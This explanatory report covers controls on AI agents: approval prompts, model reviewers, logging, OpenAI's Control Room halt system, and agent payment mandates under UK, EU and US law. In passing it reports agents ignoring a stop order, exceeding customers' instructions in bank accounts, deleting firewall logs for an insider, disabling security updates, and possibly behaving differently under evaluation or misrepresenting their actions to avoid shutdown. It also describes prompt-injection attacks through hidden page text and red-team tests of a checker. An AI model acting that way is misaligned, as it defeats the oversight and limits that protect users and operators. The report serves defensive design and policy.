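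Breeden has the stronger argument about volume, which is a reason to require approval only for the few actions that could do the most damage, where a person can spend several minutes on the decision and have the evidence they need. An organisation should not rely on approval to permit an action that would be too dangerous to allow without it, since the approver will sometimes approve an attacker's request.

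### Review by a second model

The main alternative to human approval is to have another model review the agent's requests. Chen and colleagues describe Codex's "Approve for me" mode, in which a reviewing model replaces the user in the 279 outcomes that would otherwise need human approval. Claude Code's auto mode, which became the default for many users in August 2026, checks each tool call for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. When it blocks a call, the agent looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software resumes asking the user for approval.

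In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode blocked 89.0 per cent of the commands. It blocked 800 that tired testers had approved, while the testers blocked only 6 that it had allowed. Requiring approval from both would therefore have raised the catch rate only to 89.6 per cent.

The other evidence is more mixed:

- Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained seriously harmful actions the user had not explicitly requested, against 2.4 per cent with auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.
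- Apollo Research, a company that tests AI safety, attacked the checker with synthetic examples. After Anthropic had strengthened it, its miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent.
- In a prompt-injection test that Anthropic commissioned, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 19.03 per cent of the time with full access and 5.83 per cent with Codex's reviewing model. No attack succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09 per cent had succeeded without it, so this says little about the checker.

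Model reviewers do not get tired, and they can be much better than a person who approves prompts without reading them. They still miss some attacks, and in Yan's experiment the model did slightly worse than people. Copies of a reviewing model also share its weaknesses, so their mistakes vary less than those of tired people.

The six agencies suggest that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions and that a person also approve high-stakes ones. Anthropic also recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This advice is in some tension with Anthropic's own experiment, unless these reviews are rare and deliberate rather than part of a long run of routine prompts.

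Hossain and colleagues also tried blocking actions without asking a person for approval. Their monitor records which files the agent used to make each new file, so it can detect that report.csv contains invoice rows. In a test, it caught 89.2 per cent of violations. Blocking the actions it flagged cut the share of unsafe actions carried out by one agent from 43.3 to 5.0 per cent.

### Delay and undo

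Some bad actions will get past any reviewer, so a system also needs ways to limit harm after approval. The simplest is to delay the action. If the bank holds every payment to a new payee for 24 hours and notifies the customer through its ordinary software, a customer who took 16 seconds to approve a mistaken payment has a day to cancel it. The delay protects only customers who read the notice, and it inconveniences anyone who urgently needs to pay someone new, such as a locksmith.

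Undoing an agent's action requires a copy of the earlier state that the agent cannot reach. The decision to approve an action should depend partly on whether such a copy exists. When a command could discard a programmer's unsaved changes, Claude Code's checker now looks at what would be lost before the command runs. *Let the Agent Do It?* proposes that approval prompts show people whether they could recover from an action. The law firm Pinsent Masons, in *What new rules for agentic AI in payments might look like*, expects UK rules that would let consumers pause, reverse or cap an agent's activity. A right to reverse a purchase differs from a technical undo because somebody has to get the money back from the seller.

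### Monitoring and logs

Somebody has to notice an action before they can undo it. Agents can work faster than people can watch, so the agencies recommend software that compares an agent's behaviour with its normal pattern and automatically restricts its permissions when something looks wrong. For example, if an assistant that usually pays two bills a week requests three payments in a minute, the bank could limit it to reading transactions until the customer contacts the bank.

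Investigators then need a record they can trust. The agencies describe an agent that installs security updates and has broad permission to change files. An insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, deleting the evidence of what the insider did. The agencies advise giving agents no write access to logs and holding any request to delete them until a person has reviewed it. Separate software should write each log entry from the tool call itself, because an agent's own account may be wrong. For approved actions, it also makes sense to record what the approver saw, so that investigators can tell whether the approver was careless or the screen was misleading.

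Only 20 per cent of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they logged or audited their agents' actions. The agencies acknowledge that agents' logs are long and repetitive, which makes them hard to use.

### Stopping an agent

A typed order to stop is only another message to the model, and the researcher's agent did not obey hers. A stop mechanism has to work even if the model ignores such messages. In November 2026 OpenAI described such a system for its own research, in which its most capable models run before release. OpenAI's *Control Room* says that it halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains how it works:

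1. A monitoring model examines the reasoning and actions of the model doing the job. If it finds a problem, it raises an alert or stops the job itself.
2. To stop the job, the monitoring system sends its identification number to Control Room.
3. The next time the job requests output from its model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
4. If Control Room has marked the job as stopped, the software refuses.

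The delay of up to 35 seconds arises because the software briefly stores recent permissions instead of checking afresh on every request. Saltzer and Schroeder warned against this shortcut, and OpenAI is working to reduce the delay. If Control Room fails or somebody tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until Control Room is working again. This default suits research jobs, which can usually wait. The system covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, while the company's public services have separate shutdown arrangements.

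The 35 seconds start when someone or something decides to intervene, and by then much of the harm may already have happened:

harmful actions = actions per second × (time to notice + time to decide + time to halt)

Suppose an agent sends one fraudulent email a second, a monitor notices after two minutes, and a person takes five minutes to decide to stop it. If the halt then takes 35 seconds, the agent sends 455 emails in total. An instant halt would have prevented only 35 of them, whereas a rate limit of ten emails a minute would have reduced the total to about 76. The agencies recommend such limits partly because they disrupt malicious activity before anyone notices it.

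Cutting off a model's output does not stop everything the agent has started. A program it launched earlier may keep running, and payments it requested may still be in a queue. To stop a payment assistant completely, an operator would also have to cancel its credentials and freeze its pending payments. In finance, one firm's stop button may not be enough if many firms' agents react to the same event in the same way. Breeden has raised the possibility of kill switches that would limit or halt trading across a whole market.

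### Harm that nobody can undo

None of these measures can reverse the disclosure of a customer's transactions once a stranger has read them. For the same reason, Anthropic puts the leak of a company's entire source code at the top of its ten-point scale of harm, above the deletion of rows from a live database, which a backup may restore.

Some harm cannot be undone, such as physical injury, the loss of the only copy of a file, and usually a cryptocurrency transfer to someone who will not return it. Other harm becomes permanent with time. For example, a family may lose their flat because a bank wrongly refused a payment, and the landlord may have let it to somebody else by the time the bank corrects the error. After such harm, a log can only help explain what happened, and a stop mechanism can only prevent further harmful actions. The organisation has to prevent the first harmful action, either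 by withholding the permission or by requiring approval from somebody with the time and evidence needed to refuse.

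## Payments and other financial transactions

The financial industry has let language models take part in customers' transactions, although in 2023 David C suggested keeping them out. In November 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how UK financial firms treat their customers, observed that firms were moving from experimenting with AI agents to deploying them, as Albu (2026) reported in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*. The practical questions now are who sets the agents' limits, who checks them, and who pays when they fail.

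### How agents reach the money

British banks led their European rivals in trying out agents for customer-facing tasks, partly because the FCA gave them a sandbox for experiments and a scheme for live testing, according to The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025). Payment Expert (2026) reported that NatWest and Lloyds were well into pilots by March 2026.

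Card networks and technology companies instead let agents pay through the shop's checkout. In April 2025 Visa and Mastercard each announced a programme that gives an agent a token, a number that stands in for the customer's card number. That September OpenAI launched Instant Checkout in ChatGPT, which let users in the United States buy from sellers on the marketplace Etsy without leaving the conversation. Users still had to confirm each purchase.

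Other agents log in as the customer. In October 2026, TechRadar's *AI agents are going rogue inside bank accounts* cited a report by the news site Axios that US banks were finding agents in customers' accounts, and that some seemed to do more than the customers had asked. JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley were taking steps to contain them. TechRadar's article is an opinion piece and acknowledges no confirmed epidemic of assistants emptying savings accounts.

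| Route to the money | What limits the agent |
|---|---|
| The bank's own assistant | The bank's software |
| A token used at a shop's checkout | The terms attached to the token |
| A wallet that the agent controls | The balance, plus any rules the wallet enforces |
| The customer's own login | Only the limits that apply to the customer |

Having an agent log in with the customer's password is the worst option for everyone except, perhaps, the agent's maker. The bank receives a correct password and can only guess from behaviour that software is using it. If the bank blocks whatever looks automated, it will also stop some harmless budgeting tools, and customers who want an agent may look for one that is better at passing for a person. To admit some agents and refuse others, a bank needs a way for an agent to identify itself and show what the customer has allowed.

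### From the customer's mandate to the payment

A mandate is a record of what the customer has allowed an agent to buy or pay. Suppose a customer wants a particular dehumidifier, but only if the price falls to £150 or less by Friday. The mandate might contain:

```
item        dehumidifier, model D20
maximum     £150, including delivery
merchants   two named shops
expires     Friday, 18:00
uses        one purchase
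agent       the assistant's public key
signature   made by the customer's phone
```

1. The customer reads these terms on a screen that the agent cannot alter, and approves them. The phone then signs the mandate with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and changing £150 to £1,500 would make the check fail.
2. The customer's bank or wallet provider gives the agent a credential, usually a token in place of the card number. The agent also has a secret key of its own. Because the mandate names the matching public key, a thief who copies the mandate cannot use it without the agent's secret key too.
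3. On Thursday one of the shops cuts its price to £144. The shop signs an offer that fixes the item, the price and the delivery terms.
4. The agent sends the mandate, the offer and the token for payment.
5. The bank checks both signatures, the expiry time, the shop and the amount. It also checks that the customer has not cancelled the mandate and that nobody has used it already. It then runs its normal fraud checks.
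6. The bank pays, and the companies involved keep the signed documents.

In the earlier examples of permission checks, one bank controlled the whole process. Here the evidence has to pass between companies that do not trust each other, so it needs signatures. In an ordinary card payment, the bank sees the shop and the total but usually not the items, so the shop or the wallet provider has to check that the offer is for a D20.

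If the wrong dehumidifier arrives, the documents help to show what went wrong. If the shop offered a D20 but delivered a D10, the shop probably made the mistake. If it offered a D10, the agent accepted the wrong item, and whoever should have compared the offer with the mandate failed to do so. The documents are of little help in establishing who was at fault if the mandate says only "a good dehumidifier".

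A signature proves that the phone's key was used to approve certain words, but not that the customer read or understood them. Keeping a full record also creates a privacy risk. *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?*, by the UK law firm Ashfords, points out that logs of an agent's decisions may reveal spending habits or financial vulnerability.

### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

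Companies need a common format before a bank can read a mandate that another company's agent has carried. Google published one, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025 with the support of more than 60 organisations, including Mastercard, American Express and PayPal. It uses three signed documents:

- An intent mandate records what the customer wants and the conditions for buying it.
- A cart mandate records the exact items, price and delivery details. The shop signs it first, as a promise to sell on those terms.
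- A payment mandate goes to the card network and the bank. It tells them that an agent took part and whether the customer was present at the time of purchase.

When the customer is present, the agent finds the goods, the shop signs the cart, and the customer signs that exact cart on a trusted device. The agent can recommend a bad purchase but cannot change the price after the customer has agreed. When the customer is absent, the signed intent mandate has to limit the agent instead. The agent can accept a cart that meets the mandate's conditions, and if the shop is unsure whether a cart meets them, it can ask for the customer's confirmation.

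AP2 also keeps card details from the shopping agent. A credentials provider, such as a digital wallet, holds them and releases a token for the purchase. Hidden text on a web page may mislead the agent, but the agent has no card number to reveal.

The protocol's first version was much stronger when the customer was present. Google described price limits as part of an intent mandate, but the data format in its first sample code had no separate field for a maximum amount. It had fields for shops, products, refundability and an expiry time, and left the rest to a description in ordinary language. More fields were planned for purchases made in the customer's absence. Code can enforce a number, but a model has to interpret "around £150, ideally less", and the text that misled the shopping agent might also mislead that model.

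The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and the payment company Stripe published in the same month, took a narrower approach. Its payment token works only once and has an "allowance" that specifies a maximum amount, a currency, one shop, one checkout session and an expiry time. These limits make the token of little use to a thief, but also to an agent with a task like watching prices all week, because the token is tied to a checkout that has already begun.

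An agent can make a poor choice even within a perfect mandate. If the customer allows any shop, an attacker can open one, list a D20 for £140 and hide instructions on the page for agents to prefer it. If an agent then buys it, every signature will be valid. Naming the permitted shops prevents this, but the agent may miss a bargain elsewhere.

Shops also have to choose which technical standards or protocols to adopt for agents. In *Agentic commerce in UK retail*, by the UK industry body The Payments Association, 39 per cent of respondents named uncertainty over this choice as a barrier to preparing for agents, more than named any other barrier.

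### Approval, a standing mandate or a wallet

The FCA's guidance for consumers describes several ways to give an agent authority, including approval of each transaction and letting it operate within predetermined limits, according to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026). A customer can also put a fixed sum in a separate wallet. Suppose an agent does the household shopping on a budget of £100 a month:

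| Method | Most an attacker can take | What the customer has to do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each payment | Whatever the customer approves by mistake | Check every purchase | People stop reading the requests |
| Standing mandate | £100 a month until the customer cancels it | Set the limits and read the statements | A payment within the limits may still be unwanted |
| Pre-funded wallet | The £100 in the wallet | Top it up | Money in the wallet may have less legal protection |

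Having the customer approve each purchase gives the clearest evidence of consent, and it suits a rare and expensive purchase such as a flight. It works badly for dozens of small purchases, because approving them would take the customer nearly as long as doing the shopping. Breeden's doubt about keeping a human in the loop for every agent action applies most strongly to these small purchases.

A standing mandate resembles a direct debit, which people already use to let a company take varying amounts. But a direct debit names the company that collects the money, while an agent's mandate may let the agent decide whom to pay. If the mandate names the shops and sets a monthly cap, the largest possible loss is calculated in the same way as for the bill-paying assistant with the £1,200 limit, but if it names no shops, the cap is the only protection.

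The wallet limits spending even if someone misreads the mandate or the bank's check fails, because the agent cannot spend more than the wallet holds. Automatic top-ups remove this advantage by drawing on the main account whenever the wallet runs low. The kind of money also matters, because some transfers are hard to reverse. Freshfields (2026), a law firm, asks whether banks will have to accept forms of payment that suit rapid trading between agents, such as stablecoins, which are digital tokens meant to hold a steady value against a currency. A stablecoin transfer can be as hard to reverse as the cryptocurrency transfer from Grok's wallet.

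The methods work better together. A customer could keep £100 in a wallet, let the agent spend up to £20 at named shops, and require their own approval for anything larger. Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, similarly suggests that payment companies could limit an agent's autonomy according to the transaction's value or risk.

### The Mills Review

The FCA began a review of AI in retail finance in January 2026 under Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors. In *The Mills Review*, published in July, Mills wrote that as AI moves from recommending to acting, the risks shift from harm within a single firm towards harm across the system. He thought full autonomy "seems unlikely to sit well" with current regulation or with what British society wants.

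The review keeps the Consumer Duty, the FCA's main rule on how firms treat retail customers, as its standard for AI. According to an industry comment in Retail Banker International, the Duty is under strain because good outcomes become harder to demonstrate as AI makes more decisions. For example, if an agent makes fifty purchases a month, a record that each stayed within its mandate does not show that any of them suited the customer.

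The Mills Review made seven recommendations. In *Report issued by the Mills Review*, A&O Shearman expected the FCA to examine within three to six months which activities need its permission, and to leave its main rules for firms unchanged. Addleshaw Goddard notes that a firm needs to verify both the person who grants authority and the agent that uses it, but the UK does not yet define an identity for agents, and the market has begun to set its own standards.

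### What the FCA expects of firms

The FCA has long said that it will not write rules specifically for AI. Firms welcomed this but found it hard to tell how the existing rules applied, and a parliamentary committee asked for practical guidance by the end of 2026. On 19 October the FCA published examples of good practice and areas for improvement, taken from its supervision of firms, its contact with the industry and its testing schemes. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), which carries an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, lists three areas:

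- the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers
- governance and accountability
- operational resilience, meaning a firm's ability to keep services running when something fails

The Consumer Duty requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm, give customers the information they need and support their financial aims. A bank could apply these requirements to a payment assistant by testing whether customers who struggle with forms understand the mandate screen, naming the manager responsible for the payment cap, and checking that customers can still pay their bills when the model's supplier has an outage.

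Latham & Watkins advises firms to compare each use of AI with the examples and to be ready to show how they meet the FCA's expectations. The examples may carry more weight than "guidance" implies. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that lawyers warned the FCA was preparing to act on failings it had detected at more than 200 companies.

PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026) reports that the FCA also plans a framework for agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution. The plan is consistent with the FCA's refusal to write AI rules only if the framework explains existing duties, or if agents turn out to need payment rules rather than AI rules. Linklaters' *UK payments priorities for 2026 include agentic AI and stablecoins* notes that the FCA and the Treasury have been considering whether payment rules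 have to change.

On 24 November the FCA set out its expectations for AI agents, which apply to banks, technology companies and social media platforms. A company may need the FCA's authorisation, even if it calls itself a technology provider, if its agent provides payment services, financial promotions, authorised information services, credit broking or financial advice. Stan (2026), in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*, draws the line where an agent stops giving information and starts acting, for example by moving money or arranging a loan.

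An app that only displays balances may need authorisation if its developer later adds a payment tool, even though the model is the same. The legal test therefore resembles the security test, since both depend on what the system can do with the model's output. But financial advice can require authorisation even if the agent never handles any money.

Responsibility stays with the regulated firm and its senior managers, whether the firm built the AI or bought it. Albu reports that the FCA expects a firm to show that it understands how much autonomy its systems have, what risks they create, and which controls can manage those risks in real time and under stress. The FCA sets no maximum payment, so a bank has to choose and defend its own cap. A test in which someone tries to exceed the cap with the assistant's own credentials would be better evidence than a policy document.

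Firms also have to prepare for customers who use their own agents. They should work out how to recognise an agent, what it is allowed to do, what the customer has consented to, and how the customer can get help. The FCA asks firms to consider whether to accept payments from agents, and what liabilities they would take on if they did. O'Hanlon (2026) reports in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* that the FCA again stressed the need for clear limits on 30 November.

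### Who bears the loss in the UK

Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised only if the customer consented to it, and a bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The customer may have to bear up to £35 of the loss if a card or login was stolen, and can bear the whole loss after acting fraudulently or with gross negligence. A log of the correct credentials being used does not necessarily prove that the customer consented.

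These rules assume that a person decides to make each payment. Pinsent Masons gives the example of a customer who lets an agent spend £100 a month and so never authorises any particular purchase. It is then unclear what would count as an unauthorised payment. The firm thinks regulators may divide authorisation into stages, starting with the customer's permission for the agent to act within specified limits.

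For the dehumidifier, the present rules might work out like this:

| What goes wrong | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|
| A thief steals the agent's credentials and spends £140 | The bank, unless the customer was grossly negligent |
| The agent pays £180 under a £150 mandate | The bank, if the mandate counts as the limit of consent |
| Hidden text leads the agent to buy junk for £140 | Unclear, because the payment was within the mandate |
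| The agent buys the wrong model for £144 | The customer, unless the shop takes it back |

The last case is less serious than it looks because UK consumers can cancel most online purchases within 14 days of delivery, so the customer may lose only the return postage. The law gives them no such right to cancel a bank transfer.

The third case is the hardest. Since October 2024, UK banks have had to reimburse most customers who are tricked by a fraudster into sending a bank transfer, up to £85,000. The scheme excludes card payments and was designed for cases where a person is deceived. If a hidden instruction deceives the agent while the customer is asleep, the bank could argue that the customer was not deceived, while the customer could argue that nobody consented to the payment. A court or regulator will have to decide whether deceiving an agent counts as deceiving the person it acts for.

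Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026) explains that existing agency law applies if a software agent's acts are legally those of a person or company, but that there is no recognised legal framework for delegating payment authority to the software itself. The roundtable proposes dividing responsibility according to who controls each layer of the system, such as the wallet.

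Contracts could fill the gap but may widen it. According to Ashfords, one payment may involve an AI provider, a fintech company, a wallet provider, a bank, a shop and outside data suppliers, and each may describe itself as a minor technical intermediary. Ashfords recommends that their contracts state who sets and verifies the mandate, who watches for suspicious behaviour and when the agent must stop. Even then, a customer could face six companies that each blame another. A rule that the bank refunds the customer first and recovers the money later would be much easier to use.

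### EU and US rules

EU law has the same basic structure, because the UK regulations implemented an EU directive. The customer bears up to €50 of the loss after a theft. A European rule ties a customer's authentication to one amount and payee. This works well when the customer approves each payment or signs an AP2 cart, but badly for a standing mandate, which the customer approves before anyone knows the amount or, sometimes, the shop. In November 2025, EU negotiators provisionally agreed new payment rules that make banks liable in more cases of fraud, but they were mainly concerned with criminals who pose as the bank.

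Suing the agent's maker may not help much either. The EU's new product liability law, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. It covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial loss, such as money sent to the wrong account.

US law protects customers less when they share a login than when they lose a card or code. Under Regulation E, which covers electronic transfers from consumer accounts, a customer's liability for unauthorised transfers is capped at $50 if they report the loss within two business days and $500 if they take longer. If they ignore a statement for more than 60 days, their liability for later transfers can be unlimited. But if the customer gives someone the means of access and that person exceeds the customer's instructions, the customer is fully liable under the official commentary until they tell the bank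 to stop accepting that person's transfers.

The commentary was written with relatives and colleagues in mind. Software is not legally a person, but the company that runs it is, so a bank could argue that the customer gave the login to that company. If the argument succeeds, customers using the agents that US banks found in October would bear losses even when the agent ignored their instructions. A customer whose agent was hijacked by a thief would have a better case, since the thief never had permission. Credit cards offer more protection by limiting the cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, but the limit does not apply if the person who used the card had apparent authority from the cardholder. New federal rules seem unlikely soon, so courts and card networks' dispute rules may settle these questions first.

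### The case for permitting agent payments

An agent can move money in time to avoid an overdraft charge, or detect that an insurer has raised its price. The FCA accepts that agents could widen access to financial tools and support competition. People who find banking websites difficult might gain the most, if they can understand the mandate.

Banks would not keep agents out by refusing them. The US experience suggests that some customers will hand over their passwords, which gives the agent full access to their accounts and leaves the bank with no mandate to check. Banks can give these customers a safer choice by offering a £100 wallet or a read-only connection. Freshfields raises the possibility that the Consumer Duty requires firms to accommodate customers who want autonomous payments, though firms would have to balance this against their other obligations.

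UK Finance's *Response to call for views* (2025), from the trade body for UK banks, argues that regulators should work out how existing frameworks apply instead of adding rules or guidance. The argument is strongest for fraud checks and senior managers' responsibility, which work much the same whoever starts a payment. It is weaker for consent, because the existing rules do not define what a customer who uses an agent has authorised. UK Finance's members also have a commercial interest in limiting new obligations.

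### The case for refusing them

Opponents of agent payments can point out that the customer takes on a risk that nobody can currently price. A person who approves a mandate in the UK cannot find out beforehand whether the bank will refund a payment that a hijacked agent makes within its limits. Until somebody settles this, a bank that offers agent payments is asking its customers to risk their own money on an open legal question. A bank could remove much of the objection by promising refunds in its contract, and its willingness to do so would be good evidence of how confident it is in the product.

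Scale is a further reason for caution. One attack can work on many customers, and agents could also do damage while acting exactly as their owners wish. For example, a rumour might lead a million agents to move savings out of one bank within minutes. Limits on individual customers would not prevent this, which is presumably the kind of system-wide harm that Mills had in mind.

Whether an agent should be allowed to pay without the customer's approval depends on the kind of transaction. There is already a good case for allowing small purchases from named shops using a wallet with a fixed balance, because the maximum loss is known and the customer can often return the goods. A transfer to a new payee has neither safeguard unless the bank adds a cap and a delay, and it is hard to see what benefit of using an agent would justify skipping the customer's approval.

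Borrowing and investing need even more caution. A thief with access to an account holding £8,000 can normally take no more than £8,000, but if an agent can also arrange a £10,000 loan, the possible loss rises to £18,000 and the customer is left in debt. Capping the size of each investment order does not set a firm limit on losses, because some products can lose more than the customer put in and nobody can undo a sale after the price has moved. An agent can still compare loans or draft orders for the customer to approve.

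## How national cyber security agencies' guidance compares

The FCA's expectations apply only to financial services. A hospital or manufacturer that wants to connect a model to its own records can use guidance from national cyber security agencies, which advise organisations of every kind on protecting their computers. These agencies have published advice on AI since 2022, but it is not legally binding in itself. At first they wrote mainly about protecting models from attackers, and much less about what an organisation should let a model do.

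### Protecting the model, 2022 to 2024

The NCSC's *Principles for the security of machine learning* appeared in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT. They cover any system with a component that learned its behaviour from data, and much of the advice concerns attacks on that component, such as poisoning the training data with examples that teach the model to make a particular mistake.

The NCSC also asked designers to work out what would happen to the rest of the system if the model failed or its error rate suddenly rose, and warned them not to rely on the model to detect this. One remedy it suggested was to limit the model's effect with components that don't use machine learning, such as if-then rules. A rule that refuses payments above £200 is an example. The NCSC accepted that such limits might also make the model less useful. It gave this advice before most organisations had language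 models.

The NCSC released a new version of its *Machine learning principles* on 22 May 2024, according to DataGuidance's *NCSC updates ML security principles*. The new version gives the example of a chat assistant that accepts any text from its users. An attacker could use prompt injection to reach private data, so the NCSC recommends filtering what users type and limiting the model's access to sensitive data, which still helps when the filter fails.

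In November 2023 the NCSC and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Guidelines for secure AI system development*. Agencies from 17 other countries took part, according to the NCSC's guide for managers, *AI and cyber security*. The guidelines, which the Australian Signals Directorate (2023) also published, are mainly for providers of AI systems. Under the guidelines, if an AI component has to trigger actions, such as changing files, the provider should apply "appropriate restrictions to the possible actions", with fail-safes outside the component if necessary, but the provider decides which restrictions are appropriate. The guidelines also mention least privilege, but in a list about how users interact with the system, so a provider could satisfy that item by restricting its users without examining what the model can do.

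The guidelines more firmly place responsibility for limiting risk on the provider, because users rarely have the expertise to judge the risks of AI. The provider should choose safe default settings, make users opt in to riskier capabilities, and warn them about any risk it cannot remove. An assistant that connects to everything by default and relies on the user to switch off what a task doesn't need would not meet the guidelines.

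The National Security Agency (NSA), the US intelligence agency that also protects the government's most sensitive networks, released *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) in April. Seven agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom wrote it. It advises organisations that run another company's AI system on their own premises or in a private cloud. In its announcement, the NSA (2024) named defence contractors and the owners of national security systems as the intended readers.

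For these readers, one of the main assets to protect is the model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces. They are expensive to make, and a thief who copies them has the model. The agencies recommend encrypting the weights, storing them in isolation, and requiring two people to approve access. The access controls determine which staff can reach the model. Human involvement mostly means having a person ready to step in when the organisation releases a new version.

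The NSA document also has general advice on isolating the AI system and managing risks to and from it, but little on what the model should be allowed to do in other systems. A company could follow all the advice on protecting the model's weights and still let the model transfer all the money out of the company's bank account.

### Permissions become a requirement in 2025

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, published on 31 January 2025, states that if an AI system interacts with other systems or data, its developers and operators "shall" give it only the permissions it needs to function and assess the risk of granting them. The code is voluntary, but within it "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation.

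The rules on human oversight are softer. Developers or operators "should" make oversight possible, but an organisation that counts oversight as one of its safeguards "shall" build and maintain technical measures to ensure that oversight reduces the risk. An approval prompt that reads only "Allow this action?" would probably not meet this requirement, because it doesn't give the approver the information needed to judge the action.

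The code also acknowledges that AI systems will carry a higher risk even with controls. Developers who cannot resolve a threat have to tell the system's operator, who has to tell the users. A bank that followed the code would therefore have to warn customers that hidden text might mislead its assistant.

The government intended the code to become the basis of an international standard. ETSI, a European standards body, issued a first version in April 2025 and adopted a European Standard on 8 December. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) repeats the UK rule on permissions word for word. *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, by the UK technology trade body techUK, notes that the standard also builds on the 2023 international guidelines. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the European Standard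 and withdraw any conflicting standards.

A European Standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. A hospital, for example, can require this one in its contract with a supplier, and ETSI has a companion document on how to assess whether a system complies.

The rule on permissions has a gap, because it limits permissions to what the system's function requires but does not limit the function. If a company decides that its agent's function is to settle any invoice, the agent needs permission to pay anyone, and the company can grant it without breaking the first half of the rule. Only the risk assessment might prevent this, and the company carries out that assessment itself.

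The French and German cyber security agencies, ANSSI and BSI, apply "zero trust" to LLM systems in a joint paper. A zero-trust network checks who is making each request and whether they have permission, even when the request comes from a program already inside the network. Privacy Daily's *French, German Watchdogs Issue Zero-Trust Guidance for LLM Design* (2025) reported the paper's publication in August 2025.

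A catalogue entry by Colombia's Universidad de los Andes lists the paper's six principles:

- authentication and authorisation
- restrictions on input and output
- sandboxing
- monitoring, reporting and control
- threat intelligence
- awareness

The French agency ANSSI picks out three recommendations in its short summary, *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* (2026): limit the system's access rights to what it needs, make its decisions transparent, and keep critical decisions under human supervision. These recommendations concern the application around the model more than the model itself.

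### *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*

The spring 2026 guidance deals specifically with agents. The NSA (2026) announced it on 30 April, and CISA (2026) and the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) did so on 1 May. Its other three authors are the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security and the national cyber security centres of New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

The six agencies advise organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They also suggest considering whether a repetitive task needs an agent, since simplifying or dropping a low-value process may carry less risk than automating it.

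They divide the risks into five kinds:

| Kind of risk | What goes wrong | Example from the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than it needs, or an attacker takes over its identity | A calendar assistant can read everyone's meetings, not just its user's |
| Design and configuration | The organisation sets the system up insecurely | A support agent checks its permissions at start-up and keeps relying on the old answer |
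| Behaviour | The agent pursues its goal in an unintended way | An agent told to maximise a system's uptime turns off security updates to avoid restarts |
| Structural | A fault spreads between connected agents and tools | Overloaded agents produce false outputs, which other agents accept as true |
| Accountability | Nobody can tell what caused an action | Several agents handle a payment, and the logs do not show which one made the mistake |

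The categories overlap. In the support agent example, an attacker takes over a scheduling component from another supplier, uses the outdated permissions to reach account functions, and then moves to the agents that handle billing and refunds. The organisation could have limited the attack by checking each request or separating the agents, but it did neither.

The section on behaviour also warns that an agent may act differently when under evaluation, and may misrepresent what it has done to avoid being shut down. A clean test record is therefore weaker evidence of safe behaviour than it appears, even when there is no attacker.

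### The procurement agent

To illustrate excess privilege, the agencies describe a hypothetical agent that approves purchases and writes to suppliers:

1. To avoid delays, the organisation gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. It reviews these permissions only once, when it first deploys the agent.
2. Over time, other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output and trust its actions.
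3. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, and so gains the use of the agent's privileges.
4. The attacker changes contracts and approves payments, without setting off any alerts.
5. The logs show a trusted agent at work, so the organisation takes longer to discover the fraud.

The agencies present this as a case of the confused deputy. It also shows that a risk label means little on its own. The compromised tool was low-risk until somebody connected it to an agent that could approve payments, so reviewers checking each tool in isolation would have passed it. For this reason, the agencies recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a safety engineering method for finding harm that arises from how parts interact, even when no single part has failed.

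The organisation also let one agent deal with suppliers, change their contracts and approve their payments, duties that a company would normally divide between people. If a separate system had controlled contracts, the attacker could still have approved a payment but could not have altered the contract to match it.

### Privilege, approval and gradual deployment

Most of the agencies' measures on privilege apply established principles to agents. The agencies recommend that each agent have its own identity and keys, and that the organisation keep a register of its agents and refuse access to any not on it. High-impact actions should need a temporary credential. A central policy decision point should check every request as it arrives, which would have prevented the support agent from relying on an old answer.

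The agencies also recommend dividing work between roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator". In a purchasing system, a Reader could process suppliers' emails but not make payments, which would be left to an Actuator that has no access to the emails. As in the dual LLM pattern, the separation fails if the Reader can pass free text to the Actuator.

The agencies list network egress, or sending data out of the organisation's network, among the actions that need human approval. Taken literally, this would require approval for every web search an agent makes, because each search sends data out. Approvers would get so many requests that they would soon stop reading them. It would be more practical for code to allow a short list of destinations and for a person to review only new ones.

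Before connecting an agent to real systems, organisations should decide who owns it, who approves its access, who monitors it and who can stop it, according to a summary of the NCSC's guidance reprinted by New Business. Those people should also have the power and the incentive to intervene. A manager whose bonus depends on the agent's output, for example, may hesitate to turn it off.

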